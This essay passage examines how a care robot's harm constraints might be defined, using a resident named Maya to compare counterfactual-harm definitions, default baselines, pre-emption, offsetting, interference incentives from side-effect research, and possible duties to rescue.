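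Foot discusses the argument that if we care only about total harm, anyone can make us do something terrible by threatening something worse. A tyrant could make us torture one person by threatening to torture five. This argument is especially relevant to machines. If a robot minimises breaches, someone could make it lock Maya in her room by threatening to lock up five of her neighbours. Another reason for caution is that the robot can be surer that taking the battery will strand the sixth resident than that the lift will restart.

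The strongest objection is that one side can have far more at stake than the other. If a thousand people were trapped in a burning building, hardly anyone would object to a robot borrowing someone's battery for ten minutes to help them. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe. A designer who wants such an exception has to say how large the catastrophe must be, and someone could then exploit the exception by making a big enough threat.

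### What would have happened otherwise

To obey a limit on what its own actions may cause, a robot has to know what would have happened if it hadn't acted. Records of outcomes don't contain this information. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients while the first harms none.

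They define harm as the amount by which a person would have been better off under a default action, averaged over what might have happened and ignoring cases where they would have been worse off. With control in place of utility, and no credit for control above the floor, this becomes

harm of a = average of max(0, min(τ, E(∅)) − min(τ, E(a)))

A limit on acts requires that the AI cause no loss of control. Richens and colleagues prove that no objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make an agent that maximises it do more harm than necessary, with no gain to the person. The proof assumes that people's preferences depend at least partly on outcomes. A robot that has learned only which situations people dislike can therefore enforce a state floor, but it needs a model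 of causes to follow a limit on acts.

Even a perfect model doesn't settle which default to use. Richens and colleagues consider Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and she has. They offer no general method for choosing the default, and Maya's case shows how much depends on it:

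| Default | Maya's control under it | Harm if the robot ignores her |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does nothing now | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The family never bought a robot, and hired a carer instead | 2.6 bits | 1 bit |
| The robot carries her down, as it always has | 2.6 bits | 1 bit |

The last default applies only once people expect help. The first time the lift fails, nobody may be counting on the robot. After the robot has carried Maya down 20 times, her family may stop paying for lift repairs, and a refusal would then take away something she relies on. A robot designed to keep its options open therefore has a reason to refuse the first time.

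Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome that leaves them below that level, instead of a better outcome. Not tipping a waiter counts as harm in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects them. A robot that could carry Maya down but keeps cleaning harms her if her default level is 2 bits, but not if it is 1 bit. Somebody therefore has to decide what Maya is entitled to before using the definition to judge whether the robot harmed her.

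Their approach does avoid one problem with default actions, which is that following the default never counts as harm. If the default is to follow medical guidelines, a doctor who follows them has by definition done no harm, even if the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. Similarly, if a manufacturer made the robot's usual cleaning routine the default, following it would never count as harming anyone, even if the routine locked them in.

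### When something else would have done it anyway

Suppose the robot locks the study a minute before a draught would have slammed the door and jammed it. Maya would have lost the study either way, so locking it counts as no harm under the formula. This problem, which philosophers call pre-emption, could matter a great deal in a building with several robots, because each could block a door on the grounds that another was about to. The formula also leaves a way around the protection against threats. If the tyrant threatens to lock up Maya along with her neighbours, she is no worse off if the robot locks her up than if it does nothing, so the limit on acts allows it.

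Both papers on harm solve this by holding part of the real world fixed. The draught never jammed the door, so we keep that fact and ask what would have happened if the robot hadn't locked it. The door would have been open, which means the robot did harm.

But the same step can make a rescue count as harm. Suppose a flood is about to cut Maya off from every room but one, and the robot keeps a second room accessible by shutting a hallway door. If we hold fixed the fact that the flood never reached her, the robot counts as having reduced the rooms she can reach from eight to two. Richens and colleagues accept that direct harm differs from overall harm, and that which one to use depends on the case. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom to choose the verdict.

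Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. In their example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and its driver is injured. Compared with doing nothing, the car harmed the driver but not strictly. If it could also have alerted the driver, who would then have avoided both the fence and the stationary car, the harm was strict. Whether the harm counts as strict therefore depends on which options the designers include in the model. Checking every possibility may also require too much computation. Beckers and colleagues expect the models to be small enough for this, but Richens and colleagues reply that the method can't handle choices on a continuous scale, such as the dose of a drug.

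Doing nothing was a bad default for the car on the winding road, and it can be just as bad halfway through a rescue. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that suddenly stopping is not passive if you are carrying a heavy box. If the robot is halfway down the stairs with Maya in its arms, doing nothing leaves her stuck there with no control. The limit on acts would allow the robot to set her down on a step and go back to cleaning, because that would leave her no worse off than doing nothing.

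### Guarding people and undoing help

A state floor avoids these questions about causes, but it makes the robot responsible for everything that could reduce a person's control. The surest way to stop Maya from getting stranded upstairs is to keep her out of the lift, and the robot could do this without breaching the floor because she would still have 2.6 bits downstairs. A robot that has to guard against more causes has reason to control more of her life.

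Research on side effects calls this interference, as when the agent took the sushi off the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) found that penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility led agents to interfere when the baseline was the starting state, but not when it was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. These agents were protecting their own options rather than a person's, but a state floor creates the same incentive.

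In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues formally test for interference by removing the task reward and checking whether the agent would still prefer something to its default behaviour. By this test, carrying Maya downstairs is as much interference as taking a diner's sushi, since the robot does neither for its task. Maya may want the help, but the test doesn't take that into account, so it can't distinguish rescue from meddling.

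Richens and colleagues show a similar problem with an investment example. Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the extra $10, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. It treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises only the harm it causes never reduces Alice's expected return.

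Judging an agent against what would have happened if it had done nothing has its own problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes what it achieved. For example, an agent might collect its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back. A limit on the agent's acts doesn't reward offsetting, but it may allow it. If the robot carries Maya downstairs and then would work better with the downstairs rooms empty, it could carry her back up, because she would have been stranded there if it had never acted.

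Comparing each action with doing nothing from now on would forbid this, but the robot could then ignore delayed damage, as it could with the overloaded shelf. Suppose the robot opens a window to air the house, and a draught will later jam Maya's door unless the robot closes the window. This example is adapted from one in the paper on future tasks, where an agent leaves a front door open and the wind breaks a vase.

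| Comparison | Carrying Maya back upstairs | Leaving the window open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot had never acted | allowed | forbidden |
| The robot does nothing from now on | forbidden | allowed |

Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should undo things it did on the way to completing its task, such as opening the window, but not the results the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase. They conclude that existing baselines either remove the incentive to undo anything or allow both kinds of undoing, and that researchers need a new baseline.

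A limit on the robot's acts may be easier to repair than a penalty on all changes. The robot could compare each action with whichever baseline leaves Maya more control, which would forbid both actions in the table. It would still have to predict two hypothetical histories, and the one in which it had never acted becomes harder to predict the longer it has been in the house.

### Positions in between

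One compromise is for the robot to restore only the control that it took away. It has to carry Maya down or get the lift repaired if it broke the lift, but not if the lift wore out. This matches the common belief that people should repair the damage they do, and it gives the robot no reason to guard Maya against the rest of the world. The strongest objection is that she is just as stuck either way. Bennett adds that choosing not to prevent a harm is very different from having had no part in it. The rule also makes the robot's duties depend on finding out how the lift broke, and the robot may keep the only records.

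Another option is to require a rescue when the cost is low. The robot could combine the limit on acts with a fixed penalty per missing bit, by maximising

R − c · max(τ − E, 0), subject to the limit on acts

Here c is the most reward the robot must give up to restore one missing bit. Carrying Maya down means giving up 2 units of reward to restore the one bit she is missing, so the robot does it if c is above 2. Whatever c is, the robot still can't take anyone else's battery. Limiting the sacrifice to c per bit also weakens the robot's incentive to interfere. If c is 4 and the lift has a 1% chance of failing, keeping Maya out of it is worth only 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 units.

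The strongest reply is that small losses from rescues add up. If a robot in a large care home made 30 rescues a day and lost 2 units on each, it would lose 60 units a day, far more than it gains by cleaning, even though each rescue passes the test. A daily limit would prevent this, but anyone who got stuck after the limit was reached would have to wait until the next day.

The robot could instead have a duty to rescue only the people in its care. Foot gives looking after one's children or aged parents as examples of positive duties, which are stricter than charity. Even these don't justify injuring others, since a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children. So a care robot would have to carry Maya down but couldn't strand a neighbour to do it. But it would have no duty to free a visitor trapped in the lift, even if it stood beside the button that would release them. Requiring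 easy rescues for everyone and more demanding ones for people in the robot's care would fix this, and it seems the most defensible of these arrangements.

Any duty to rescue should also depend on the person's consent when they can give it. Otherwise, the robot will carry Maya away when she wants to stay and read her book. People in the robot's care also need to know in advance what help they can count on. If Maya's family stopped repairing the lift because the robot always carried her, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to remove that service in an overnight update and then claim that the robot is merely doing nothing when it no longer carries her.
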